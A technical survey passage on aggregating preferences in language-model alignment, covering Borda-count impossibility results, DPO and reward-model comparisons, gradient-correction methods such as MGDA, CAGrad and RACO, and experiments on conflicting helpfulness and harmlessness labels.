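A better training loss can't solve the problem if the labels are anonymous. Suppose that 60% of labels favor answer A over answer B. Everyone might have the same mild preference for A, with a reward difference of 0.41. Alternatively, four-fifths of people might have a difference of 1.1 and choose A 75% of the time, while the remaining fifth strongly prefer B, with a difference of −10. A would again get almost exactly 60% of the labels, and a tiny adjustment to the differences would make the match exact. But the average difference is now about −1.1, so B is the better answer on average. If the difference for that fifth were −20, the average would drop to about −3.1 and the labels would look the same.

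Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for people who always choose the answer they prefer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extended it to Bradley-Terry choices and showed that the error can be arbitrarily large with only two annotators and two answers. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with the reward difference. These theorems apply to every algorithm, with or without a reward model. An even split is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when the data can distinguish the two.

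Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the Borda and average-reward orders are the same despite disagreement if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Random lapses of attention might fit this assumption, but it fails when one group wants a dangerous answer that another strongly opposes, while both agree about a bland one.

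If the dataset records that the same person labelled two pairs, the developer can estimate how much reward differences vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to approximately correct DPO's predicted vote shares. They simulated 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three groups whose favourites were ten places apart. Ordinary DPO favoured answers near the middle group's favourite, while the corrected version favoured those near the other two groups' favourites, which had the highest average reward. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given further assumptions about its structure. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument for asking annotators to compare three answers at a time.

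### Labels from every group

If a developer knows the groups and has one label from each group on every pair, a direct loss can find the best model for the average reward, but only without using most of the data.

It works by keeping only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Let $\Delta_u$ be group $u$'s reward for A minus its reward for B. If the groups choose independently under Bradley-Terry, then

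$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose A})}{\Pr(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

The exponent is the average reward difference times the number of groups, so the developer can run DPO on the unanimous pairs with the margin multiplied by the number of groups. The best margin will then equal the average reward difference.

In the summary example, the three groups' differences between medium and short are +1, −3 and +1. All three choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9%. Short wins 73% of the unanimous votes, as it should, but the loss discards more than 90% of the labelled pairs. On short against long, where two groups are firmly opposed, it discards 98%. The method relies on people occasionally choosing against their own preference. If the opposed groups never did so, they would never agree, and the loss would have no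 data on that pair.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a consistent loss must give zero influence to the discarded pairs, those with a split vote. They call a loss consistent if, with unlimited data, its minimum is the best model for the average reward. Their theorem covers four or more equally large groups with Bradley-Terry preferences, and losses that depend on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to them. The proof considers populations in which most groups are almost certain of their choice, so that only a few patterns of votes can occur. The influences of those patterns on the model have to cancel at the correct margin. With at least four groups, they do so in every such population only if a split vote has no influence.

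Split votes contain information, and a model of a single group's preferences can use all of that group's labels. The researchers therefore conclude that getting both consistency and efficient use of data requires training a separate reward model for each group. A developer can then average the models' scores, relabel the dataset by the average and run DPO on the new labels, without reinforcement learning. Each group's model requires extra training and storage.

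This seriously limits direct methods because it rules out a single loss that does everything at once. It is still possible to train one DPO model per group and use the models' implicit rewards as the separate scores, or to blend their outputs with multi-objective decoding.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated labels from three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. With anonymous labels, an explicit reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, compared with 67.4% for DPO. With unanimous labels, the figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, the researchers resampled the simulated votes on each pair until all three groups agreed. This kept every pair in the training set, so the experiment didn't measure the harm from discarding pairs on which the groups disagree. The large gap between the reward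 model and DPO may not carry over to ordinary preferences, because the rewards depended only on length and DPO used a uniform distribution in place of the usual reference model.

### Reward models share the problem

Using a single explicit reward model does not avoid the Borda count, since Siththaranjan and colleagues first proved the result for reward models. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats DPO and two-stage RLHF as equivalent and measures how much average utility both can lose. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter sets how sharply choices respond to them. When it is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. At that value, with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average utility, and RLHF and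 DPO guarantee at least 16% if there is no limit on distance from the reference model.

The guarantee gets much worse when training has to stay near the reference model: the possible loss can grow exponentially with the sharpness of people's choices, and for some ways of selecting pairs it has no bound. In the exponential case, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the trained model can hardly ever give. Fitting those comparisons makes the scores less accurate for the two answers that the model can actually choose between. Gölz and colleagues find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It trains a model that no permitted rival would beat in a pairwise vote, without scoring answers individually.

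Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close copy of an existing answer can also substantially change the rewards fitted by an explicit reward model. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, which provably fixes the problem, although the developer must decide how to measure similarity.

### A defence of the Borda count

Some writers on voting theory regard the Borda count as a good way to settle disagreements. Halpern and colleagues, citing the economist Eric Maskin among others, say it selects compromises and penalises polarising answers. On this view, a medium-length summary that everyone finds acceptable may be a better default than one that a third of users love. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers.

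The defence is weaker when a minority objects intensely. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, while the other 10% find A offensive, with rewards of −10 for A and 0.5 for B. A's average reward is −0.1, well below B's 0.5, but A has the higher Borda count, at 0.53 against 0.47, because the Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers.

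Average reward isn't a neutral standard either. Shirali and colleagues argue for it because Bradley-Terry leaves an unknown constant in each person's rewards, and only weighted sums give the same ranking whatever the constants are. But the size of a Bradley-Terry reward depends on how consistently someone chooses, so careful annotators get more influence than careless ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably choose the Borda count, but a version whose outcome depends on how answers were sampled is harder to defend if nobody chose the sampling with that in mind.

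### From groups of people to objectives

When objectives are labelled, the developer usually knows whether a label concerns helpfulness or harmlessness. The developer can then fit each objective separately, so the impossibility result for anonymous labels does not apply.

Loss weighting loses part of this advantage. If both objectives have labels on the same pairs, adding their weighted losses is the same as pooling two groups whose sizes match the weights. The trained model therefore ranks answers by a weighted Borda count, which depends on which answers were sampled and can favour an answer that is passable on both objectives.

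Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, without specifying which objective each label reflected. They then tested it on pairs of safe and harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. It scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A reward model that predicted a range of scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, reduced the 25% to 13%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers could instead combine separate models for each objective if they had recorded the objective behind each label.

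The unanimity method can be adapted to two objectives with unequal weights, which the theorem on consistent losses doesn't directly cover. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a developer could collect four independent helpfulness labels and one harmlessness label on each pair, and keep only the pairs on which all five agree. For the earlier pair, in which A is more helpful than B by 1 and less harmless by 5, the log-odds that a unanimous vote favors A are 4 × 1 − 5 = −1. Dividing by five gives −0.2, exactly the margin under reward weighting. But all five labels would agree on this pair only about 0.7% of the time. MODPO and multi-objective decoding are meant to give the same margin without discarding split votes, because they model the objectives separately before combining them.

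## When objectives pull the gradient in opposite directions

With loss weighting, the point where training settles on each pair is known, but training reaches it only through many small steps. At each step, every objective has its own gradient, the direction in parameter space in which its loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. When the gradients disagree, a step based on their weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen another. Chen and colleagues argue that weighted sums can miss steps that would have improved every objective. Their method, RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives), looks for those steps while keeping the user's weights.

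### Gradients on one pair and on a batch

Take a prompt for which the helpfulness label names answer A and the harmlessness label names answer B, and let $z$ be the margin of A over B. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes the DPO gradient on a pair as a positive factor times a direction that depends only on the two answers' log-probabilities. For the two objectives this gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{helpful}} = -\sigma(-z)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}} = \sigma(z)\,\nabla z$$

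The two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but they are the same size only when the margin $z$ is zero. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradients cancel at $z = \log 4$, so training on the weighted loss converges to that margin.

No step can improve both objectives on this pair, because each loss depends on the model only through $z$, and any change in $z$ lowers one loss and raises the other.

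A batch of several pairs leaves more room to reduce both losses. Suppose the objectives also conflict on a second pair, where the margin already favours the helpful answer by 2, while the first pair's margin is still zero. If the model can adjust the pairs separately, it can lower the second margin by a small amount, $\epsilon$, and raise the first by the same amount. The helpfulness loss then rises by $0.12\epsilon$ on the second pair and falls by $0.50\epsilon$ on the first. The harmlessness loss falls by $0.88\epsilon$ on the second pair and rises by $0.50\epsilon$ on the first. Both losses fall by $0.38\epsilon$ overall, because each one rises on the pair where it is less sensitive to the margin. This sensitivity doesn't measure how dangerous the answer is.

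Pairs on which the labels agree also help, because they contribute the same gradient to both objectives. At the start of training every margin is zero. If both objectives label every pair, their gradients are then

$$g_{\mathrm{helpful}} = M + C, \qquad g_{\mathrm{harmless}} = M - C$$

where $M$ comes from the agreeing pairs and $C$ from the conflicting ones. Researchers usually say that two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. Here the inner product is $\|M\|^2 - \|C\|^2$, so the gradients conflict if the conflicting pairs have the stronger combined pull. If a batch contains only conflicting pairs, $M$ is zero and the first step can't improve both objectives.

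### Pareto-critical points and MGDA

A model is Pareto-critical, or Pareto-stationary, if no direction reduces every objective's loss to first order. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, equals zero. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, as Sener and Koltun (2018) note in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*.

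On a single conflicting pair, every margin $z$ is Pareto-stationary, because the helpfulness gradient weighted by $\sigma(z)$ and the harmlessness gradient weighted by $\sigma(-z)$ always sum to zero. This holds whether the model almost always writes A or almost always writes B. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its reward-based method converges to a Pareto-stationary point and describes this as a balanced trade-off. But the definition of Pareto stationarity doesn't require balance or take the user's weights into account.

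The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches for such points directly. At each step it finds the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \big\|\alpha\, g_1 + (1-\alpha)\, g_2\big\|$$

If the shortest vector is zero, the model is Pareto-critical and training stops. Otherwise, a small enough step against this vector improves every objective.

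An invented model with two parameters makes the arithmetic easy. Let the helpfulness gradient be $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and the harmlessness gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The inner product is −1, so they conflict. First-order progress on an objective is the inner product of its gradient with the vector that training subtracts from the parameters. Sener and Koltun's formula for two objectives gives

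$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{3}{5}$$

MGDA therefore subtracts a multiple of (0.2, 0.4), and progress is 0.2 on each objective. The update would be the same if the user had asked for weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

MGDA is also sensitive to the size of the gradients. If the harmlessness gradient shrank to a tenth of its length, its coefficient would rise from 0.40 to 0.90, because MGDA minimizes the length of the weighted average, and putting more weight on a short gradient makes that average shorter. An objective that training has nearly satisfied can therefore dominate the update and stall progress on the others.

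### CAGrad

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* to control where training ends up. Their method starts from the ordinary combined gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for a step $d$ that does as much as possible for the objective with the least progress:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_i\ g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|$$

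The correction radius $c$ limits how far the step can depart from $g_0$. When $c$ is zero, the method is plain gradient descent, and as $c$ grows without limit, it becomes MGDA. For any $c$ below 1, the correction is shorter than $g_0$, so it can't cancel the combined gradient, and training still moves toward a stationary point of the original loss.

The argument for the method is that plain gradient descent can struggle even when the combined loss is exactly what the developer wants. In a steep valley of the loss surface, one objective's gradient can overwhelm the other's, so training bounces between the walls and makes no progress along the floor. In a two-parameter test, plain descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and another gradient-correction method reached the Pareto set from all five.

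Liu and colleagues used the average of the gradients as $g_0$ and left other user-specified objectives for future work. Chen and colleagues use one such objective, the weighted DPO loss, and set $g_0$ to its gradient. On a single conflicting pair, the correction only shortens the step. The least harmful permitted step is the plain step multiplied by $1-c$, so when $c$ is 0.4, the model moves in the same direction at 60% of the speed and stops at the same margin.

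### RACO's algorithm

The user supplies the weights $w_i$, the radius $c$ and a learning rate $\eta$. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of preference pairs.
2. For each objective $i$, compute its DPO loss on the minibatch and the gradient $g_i$.
3. Form the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Plain loss weighting would use this as its step.
4. Find correction coefficients $a_i$, each at least zero and together summing to 1, that minimise $G^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G\|$, where $G = \sum_i a_i g_i$.
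5. Cap each coefficient at the user's weight: $\tilde a_i = \min(a_i, w_i)$.
6. Form the capped mixture $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde a_i g_i$.
7. Add to $g_0$ a vector of length $c\,\|g_0\|$ in the direction of $\tilde G$. If $\tilde G$ is zero, keep $g_0$ unchanged.
8. Subtract $\eta$ times the result from the model's parameters.

Line 4 solves CAGrad's problem in an equivalent form that has one unknown per objective instead of one per model parameter. For two objectives, this form reduces to a quadratic equation, which takes almost no time to solve once the gradients are known.

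The cap in line 5 is new. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad often put a large coefficient on the objective the user had given little weight, because the weighted step usually harms that objective. They write that the cap prevents any objective from counting for more than its assigned importance, which is true of the coefficients in line 5. But line 7 rescales the correction to its full length however much the cap has removed, so the cap changes only the mix of objectives in the correction.

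### A worked example

The gradients are again (1, 0) and (−1, 1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the weighted gradient is (0.6, 0.2). The radius is 0.8. The table shows first-order progress under each method. Because the steps differ in length, the last column rescales each one to the length of the plain step. No cited paper reports these figures.

| Method | Step | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Both, at equal length |
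|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 and −0.40 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| Uncapped correction (CAGrad) | (0.31, 0.61) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| Capped correction (RACO) | (0.66, 0.70) | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.43 and 0.03 |

The plain step makes the model less harmless. The uncapped correction puts coefficients of 0.22 on helpfulness and 0.78 on harmlessness, and its step has the same direction as MGDA's. With two objectives, the directions match whenever both coefficients are positive and MGDA also mixes both gradients, because the correction then makes equal progress on both objectives, and only one direction in the plane of the two gradients does that. The user's weights affect only the length of the step, which is why CAGrad had to be changed for this purpose.

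The cap lowers the harmlessness coefficient from 0.78 to 0.20. The capped mixture has a length of 0.20, and line 7 scales it up to 0.51. Harmlessness then accounts for 47% of the coefficients in the correction and 34% of those in the whole step, compared with the 20% the user specified.

RACO's step seems to do better than the plain step on both objectives, but it is also about one and a half times as long. At equal length, it makes 0.17 less progress on helpfulness than the plain step, but makes a small gain on harmlessness where the plain step loses 0.40. That may be a good trade-off, but it differs from the one the weights specify for a step of that length.

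The example also shows that the cap's effect is sensitive to the radius. At any radius below about 0.75, line 4 puts a coefficient of 1 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness. Capping the 1 at 0.2 and rescaling the result to full length restores the original correction, so the cap has no effect when the correction is most one-sided. At a radius of 0.7, progress is 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.23 on harmlessness with or without the cap. At a radius of 0.8, progress with the cap is 0.66 on helpfulness and 0.05 on harmlessness.

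### The convergence theorem

Write $\mathcal{L}_w$ for the weighted sum of the DPO losses, which plain loss weighting also minimises. Chen and colleagues assume that the gradients change smoothly, that the learning rate is small enough, and that $c$ is below 1. After $T$ steps from starting parameters $\theta_0$, the smallest gradient of $\mathcal{L}_w$ encountered so far satisfies

$$\min_{t<T} \big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_w(\theta_t)\big\|^2 \le \frac{2\,\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

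The gradient of the weighted loss therefore shrinks towards zero, and any point where training settles is both a stationary point of that loss and Pareto-critical.

Every stationary point of a weighted loss is Pareto-critical, so Pareto-criticality is no advantage over plain loss weighting here. A direction that reduced every loss to first order would also reduce their weighted sum, which is impossible at a stationary point. Plain loss weighting satisfies the same theorem with $c = 0$, where the bound is tighter. The bound is 1.2 times as large at a radius of $c = 0.4$, and 2.8 times as large at $c = 0.8$.

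The proof also doesn't depend on how RACO chooses its correction. It requires only that the correction's length be at most $c\,\|g_0\|$, so a correction in a random direction within that length would have the same guarantee. The theorem shows that RACO's correction doesn't stop training from reaching a stationary point of the weighted loss. It gives no reason to expect a different trade-off from the one that loss weighting specifies, or a more faithful one.

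RACO could still reach a better solution in practice. A neural network's loss can have many stationary points, and a corrected path may lead to a better one or escape a valley where plain descent gets stuck. Only experiments can show whether this happens in preference training.

### The acceleration theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove that, with two objectives, capping never weakens the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss from a single step. The guarantee is strictly stronger when the gradients aren't parallel, both correction coefficients are positive and the coefficients differ from the user's weights. This is because the cap always moves the mix part of the way back towards the user's weights, which brings the correction's direction closer to that of the weighted gradient.

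This compares capped correction with uncapped correction, so it doesn't establish that either is faster than having no correction. The paper's own illustration has two prompts on which the objectives disagree completely, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95:

| Method | Weighted loss after 1 step | Weighted loss after 100 steps | Loss on the low-weight objective after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.87 |
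| Uncapped correction | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.77 |
| Capped correction | 0.39 | 0.22 | 2.19 |

Capping is ahead after one step, but plain descent is ahead after 100. The lowest possible weighted loss in this problem is about 0.199, so plain descent has nearly converged. The problem has only one stationary point, so by the convergence theorem all three methods would eventually produce the same model. Until then, the corrected runs look more balanced because they have harmed the low-weight objective less. Developers usually stop training a language model before it converges, so some of the apparent benefit of gradient correction there could also come from incomplete convergence.

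Chen and colleagues list several limits of their theory. Their proof treats every gradient as exact, although the algorithm uses minibatches. Extending the proof to minibatches would require controlling the noise in the gradients and the sensitivity of the cap to that noise. The jump between radii of 0.7 and 0.8 in the worked example suggests that this sensitivity could be considerable. Judging by its title, *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) studies minibatch noise in this family of methods. Chen and colleagues also don't establish that training finds a globally Pareto-optimal model, how many preference pairs it would need to recover a desired trade-off, or whether the trade-offs measured on the training data carry over to the wider population.

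### Tests of the cap and the radius

Chen and colleagues tested the cap by training summarization models with and without it. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the uncapped correction put a large coefficient on the less important objective, as the theory predicts, and capping improved results on both objectives. Across five weight settings, the cap helped most at 0.8 and 0.2 and made little difference near equal weights, where it takes effect less often.

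The researchers measured success in these tests with their own margin. For each held-out pair, they subtracted the log-probability of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, applied the sigmoid, and averaged the results, without using the reference model. On a conflicting pair, the values for the two objectives always add up to 1, because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$. Both averages can therefore rise together only if the model improves on pairs where the objectives agree. The cap raised both averages, so it must have improved learning on those pairs, but this measure can't show whether the model also handled conflicts more as the user wanted.

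The researchers tuned the radius for each type of model and chose 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and 0.8 for models without instruction tuning. They also compared 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 on Qwen. A larger radius modestly improved quality and made the summaries wordier, though they judged performance fairly insensitive to the radius within this range. The radius still shifted the balance between quality and brevity while the weights stayed fixed. In theory, the end point satisfies the same condition for every radius below 1, so either training stopped early or different radii led to different stationary points.

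### Other gradient corrections from 2026

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Like RACO, it computes a separate DPO gradient for each objective and trains no reward model, but it takes no weights from the user. It divides each gradient by its objective's current loss before solving MGDA's problem, then applies the resulting coefficients to the original gradients. This gives a larger coefficient to an objective with a high loss and a small gradient, which probably still needs a lot of improvement.

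In a two-parameter test, the new method reached the optimum in 265 steps, equal weighting took 1,201, and standard MGDA stalled. The two objectives shared a single optimum, so the test measured speed and involved no trade-off.

The gains on language models were much smaller. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained models of 0.5 and 2.6 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with separate labels for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. For both models and every objective, the new method's net win rate (wins minus losses) was only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher than that of equal weighting. The significance tests compared each method with the untrained model, so the differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

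The researchers offer two reasons why the conflicts may have been mild. First, the four objectives overlap, and their pairs come from the same answers. Second, DPO's pull towards the reference model acts on every objective alike, which can make their gradients more similar, particularly with a large $\beta$; they used 0.5, five times the common default. They passed the combined gradient to Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update separately for each parameter, so a direction that improves every objective may no longer do so after rescaling.

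Methods that do account for the user's wishes express them in different ways. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) notes that classical Pareto-stationary methods don't determine which trade-off to choose. It builds on an older technique that first steers the losses towards stated proportions and then descends towards the Pareto front. The user's numbers then describe a ratio of losses rather than an exchange rate or a share of the vote.

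Other researchers rank the objectives. *ORPG* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, removes the part of the secondary objective's gradient that opposes the primary objective's gradient. If helpfulness is primary in the worked example, the harmlessness gradient becomes (0, 1). Adding the two gradients gives a step of (1, 1), with progress of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. Varam and AlHajri, in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, change the primary direction just enough to make some progress on the secondary objectives, and one setting controls the size of the change. They tested this on compressing neural networks, not on preference training.

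Methods that compare gradients need a separate gradient for each objective. According to *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), storing these in full takes too much memory to be practical for large language models. The paper instead resolves conflicts within one block of parameters at a time, so the extra memory doesn't grow with the number of objectives. But a step that improves every objective may exist for the whole model but not within every block, so resolving conflicts block by block solves a different problem from resolving them across the whole model.

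Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, avoid separate gradients by giving conflicting pairs less weight. They study preference data combined with a score for a further criterion, such as length or correctness. Pairs whose preferred answer scores worse push the model away from the criterion, and the other pairs pull it back. At the start of training, every pair has the same learning signal. If a given difference in cost also has about the same effect on each kind of pair, a ratio computed from the data predicts which side will win:

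$$\rho = \frac{\text{total cost saved on agreeing pairs}}{\text{total cost added on conflicting pairs}}$$

When the ratio $\rho$ is at least 1, the method leaves DPO unchanged. Otherwise, it reduces the average weight of the conflicting pairs to $\rho$, with the largest reductions for the most severe conflicts. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, the preferred answer was the longer one in 57% of the pairs used, and $\rho$ is 0.71. In training runs at several weights, answers stopped getting longer at a weight of about 0.76, close to the predicted 0.71. The prediction was less accurate elsewhere. For one set of maths problems, the predicted weight was 0.80 and the observed weight was about 0.50.

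During training they also add a multiple of the cost difference to each pair's margin. This is equivalent to subtracting a cost penalty from the reward, so the method changes the training target, while RACO changes how training moves toward the same target. The strength of the penalty is set from the data to aim for zero drift, so users have no weight to adjust if they want a different trade-off.

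The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main comparison on HelpSteer2, plain DPO raised the expected answer length by 59 characters and the new method raised it by 19. But in the experiment that varied the weight of conflicting pairs, plain DPO raised it by 20 characters, with an identical preference score. Plain DPO's figures show the same discrepancy on the other three datasets, where the new method's length drift is larger than the lower of plain DPO's two figures.

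## Controlled experiments on the share of conflicting pairs

Gradient corrections don't change the conflicts in a dataset. Researchers can also vary how many conflicting pairs the dataset contains and compare the trained models, as Li and colleagues did most directly. With fewer conflicts, their models reached better trade-offs, but changing the weights had less effect.

### How common conflicts are

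Li and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if the labels for any two objectives disagree. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the share one would expect if every label were an independent coin toss:

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 88% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 94% |

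In slightly more than half of BeaverTails pairs, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. The HelpSteer objectives, which include helpfulness, correctness and coherence, mostly agree.

The rate also depends on which objectives researchers choose and who judges them. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that in 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, the preferred answer did not score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

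### Varying the share from 0% to 90%

Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained Alpaca-7B on each set with DPO soups, which averages the parameters of single-objective models, and with MODPO, which puts one objective's estimated reward into another's DPO loss. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer. Public reward models scored the results.

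As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the Pareto fronts fell for both methods on both datasets. Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell more than those for correctness and verbosity. With 90% conflicting pairs, the DPO soups front was close to the performance of the model before preference training. In a repeat of the BeaverTails experiment with DPO soups on LLaMA-2-7B, the scores were higher but fell in the same way.

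Li and colleagues attribute the decline to contradictory training targets, using the simplification that the two losses on a conflicting pair are exact opposites. This explanation fits DPO soups poorly, since each model trains on only one objective's labels, so its targets don't contradict each other. The problem instead arises when the models' parameters are averaged. If the labels are nearly opposite, training might move one model's parameters by $+\Delta$ and the other's by about $-\Delta$. Averaging them with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then gives roughly the starting model, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a shift of only about $0.6\Delta$.

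Keeping the sets the same size also mixes two effects. In a set of 1,000 pairs, going from 0% to 90% conflict adds 900 conflicting pairs and removes 900 pairs in which one answer is better on both objectives. The removed pairs are the ones that train a model to improve on both at once. If the front falls, this design can't show whether the cause is the added conflicting pairs or the loss of agreeing ones.

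### Less conflict, less steerability

Reducing conflict generally made the models less steerable. Across the same set of weights, scores on both objectives covered a narrower range. A developer who filters out conflicting pairs may therefore get a better model at most weights but lose some of the ability to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Li and colleagues conjecture that filtering makes the data less varied, so that no model can go as far towards a single objective. A simpler explanation for DPO soups is that when no pairs conflict, the two objectives have identical labels, so the method trains the same model twice. Apart from randomness in training, every weighted average of the two is also that same model.

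A high, narrow front suits a developer who wants one good general-purpose model, but a developer who needs a cautious model for one product and a permissive one for another might prefer a lower, wider front.

Selecting BeaverTails pairs without conflicts probably removes many dangerous requests, so differences in subject matter between the training sets, as well as in label agreement, may affect the results. The HelpSteer experiment had only 970 training pairs to draw on. Both base models date from 2023. The reward models used for evaluation on BeaverTails came from the group that made the dataset, so they may reflect the same labelling patterns.

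### Replacing the conflicting answers

Because conflicts are so common, Li and colleagues don't recommend discarding them. Their remedy, SIPO, looks for a third answer that beats both originals on every objective:

1. Train one DPO model per objective.
2. For each conflicting pair, blend the models' output probabilities at several weights (the MOD method) and sample an answer at each weight.
3. Have a model list the flaws in each answer, then have the blend that wrote it produce a revision.
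4. Score the candidates with the implicit rewards of the single-objective models and of several parameter averages. Keep a candidate only if it beats both original answers on every score. If several qualify, take the one with the highest average.
5. Retrain each single-objective model to prefer the new answer to both originals, with an extra term that keeps the new answer's probability high.
6. Blend the retrained models at the user's weights.

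The procedure produced 2,102 new answers from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs and 369 from 582 HelpSteer pairs. The researchers report average gains over the baselines of 2.1 in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward on BeaverTails.

Removing the filter in step 4 hurt performance more than removing the revision in step 3. Without the filter, SIPO did worse on HelpSteer than plain MOD at some weights. Running the second round of training on the original conflicting labels instead of the new answers gave the worst results of the designs compared, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. When applied to pairs without conflicts, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD.

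The new answers are meant to beat the originals on both objectives, but those for BeaverTails were much more harmless and scored lower on helpfulness. Their average helpfulness reward was about 0.4 (11.75%) below that of the answers labelled more helpful. The filter had accepted them because it relied on the models' own implicit rewards, which didn't match the external reward model's scores. On HelpSteer, the new answers beat the originals on both objectives, by 6% on correctness and 27% on verbosity.

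SIPO might also reduce steerability. Step 5 uses the same new preferences for every single-objective model, so these preferences don't help distinguish the helpfulness model from the harmlessness model.

### Training only on conflicts, or only on agreement

Xu and colleagues split a dataset instead of sampling it at fixed ratios. They first trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness, then trained it for helpfulness on pairs from UltraFeedback. The harmlessness model's implicit reward determined which pairs conflicted. The harmless rate is the share of answers to dangerous requests that a safety classifier accepted, and GPT-4o judged helpfulness against the model before any preference training:

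| Second round of training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Conflicting pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Agreeing pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the agreeing pairs preserved harmlessness but improved helpfulness much less. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because there were fewer agreeing pairs. Training on the conflicting pairs shifted the balance strongly towards helpfulness, in line with their labels.

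In a follow-up, the researchers built a dataset of agreeing pairs from newly sampled answers and added some mildly conflicting ones. As the added share rose from 0% to 10% to 20%, the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1% to 75.0%, while the helpfulness win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% to 74.3%. Because the agreeing pairs stayed in the dataset, this design avoids the substitution problem in Li and colleagues' experiment. The results suggest that a small share of conflicts, all favouring the same objective, shifts the balance between objectives rather than simply corrupting the data. However, no one set that balance by specifying a weight.

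Xu and colleagues also trained on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data, giving the objectives equal weight. These results help to show how much of the improvement comes from removing conflicts:

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by average reward | 94.0% | 70.1% |
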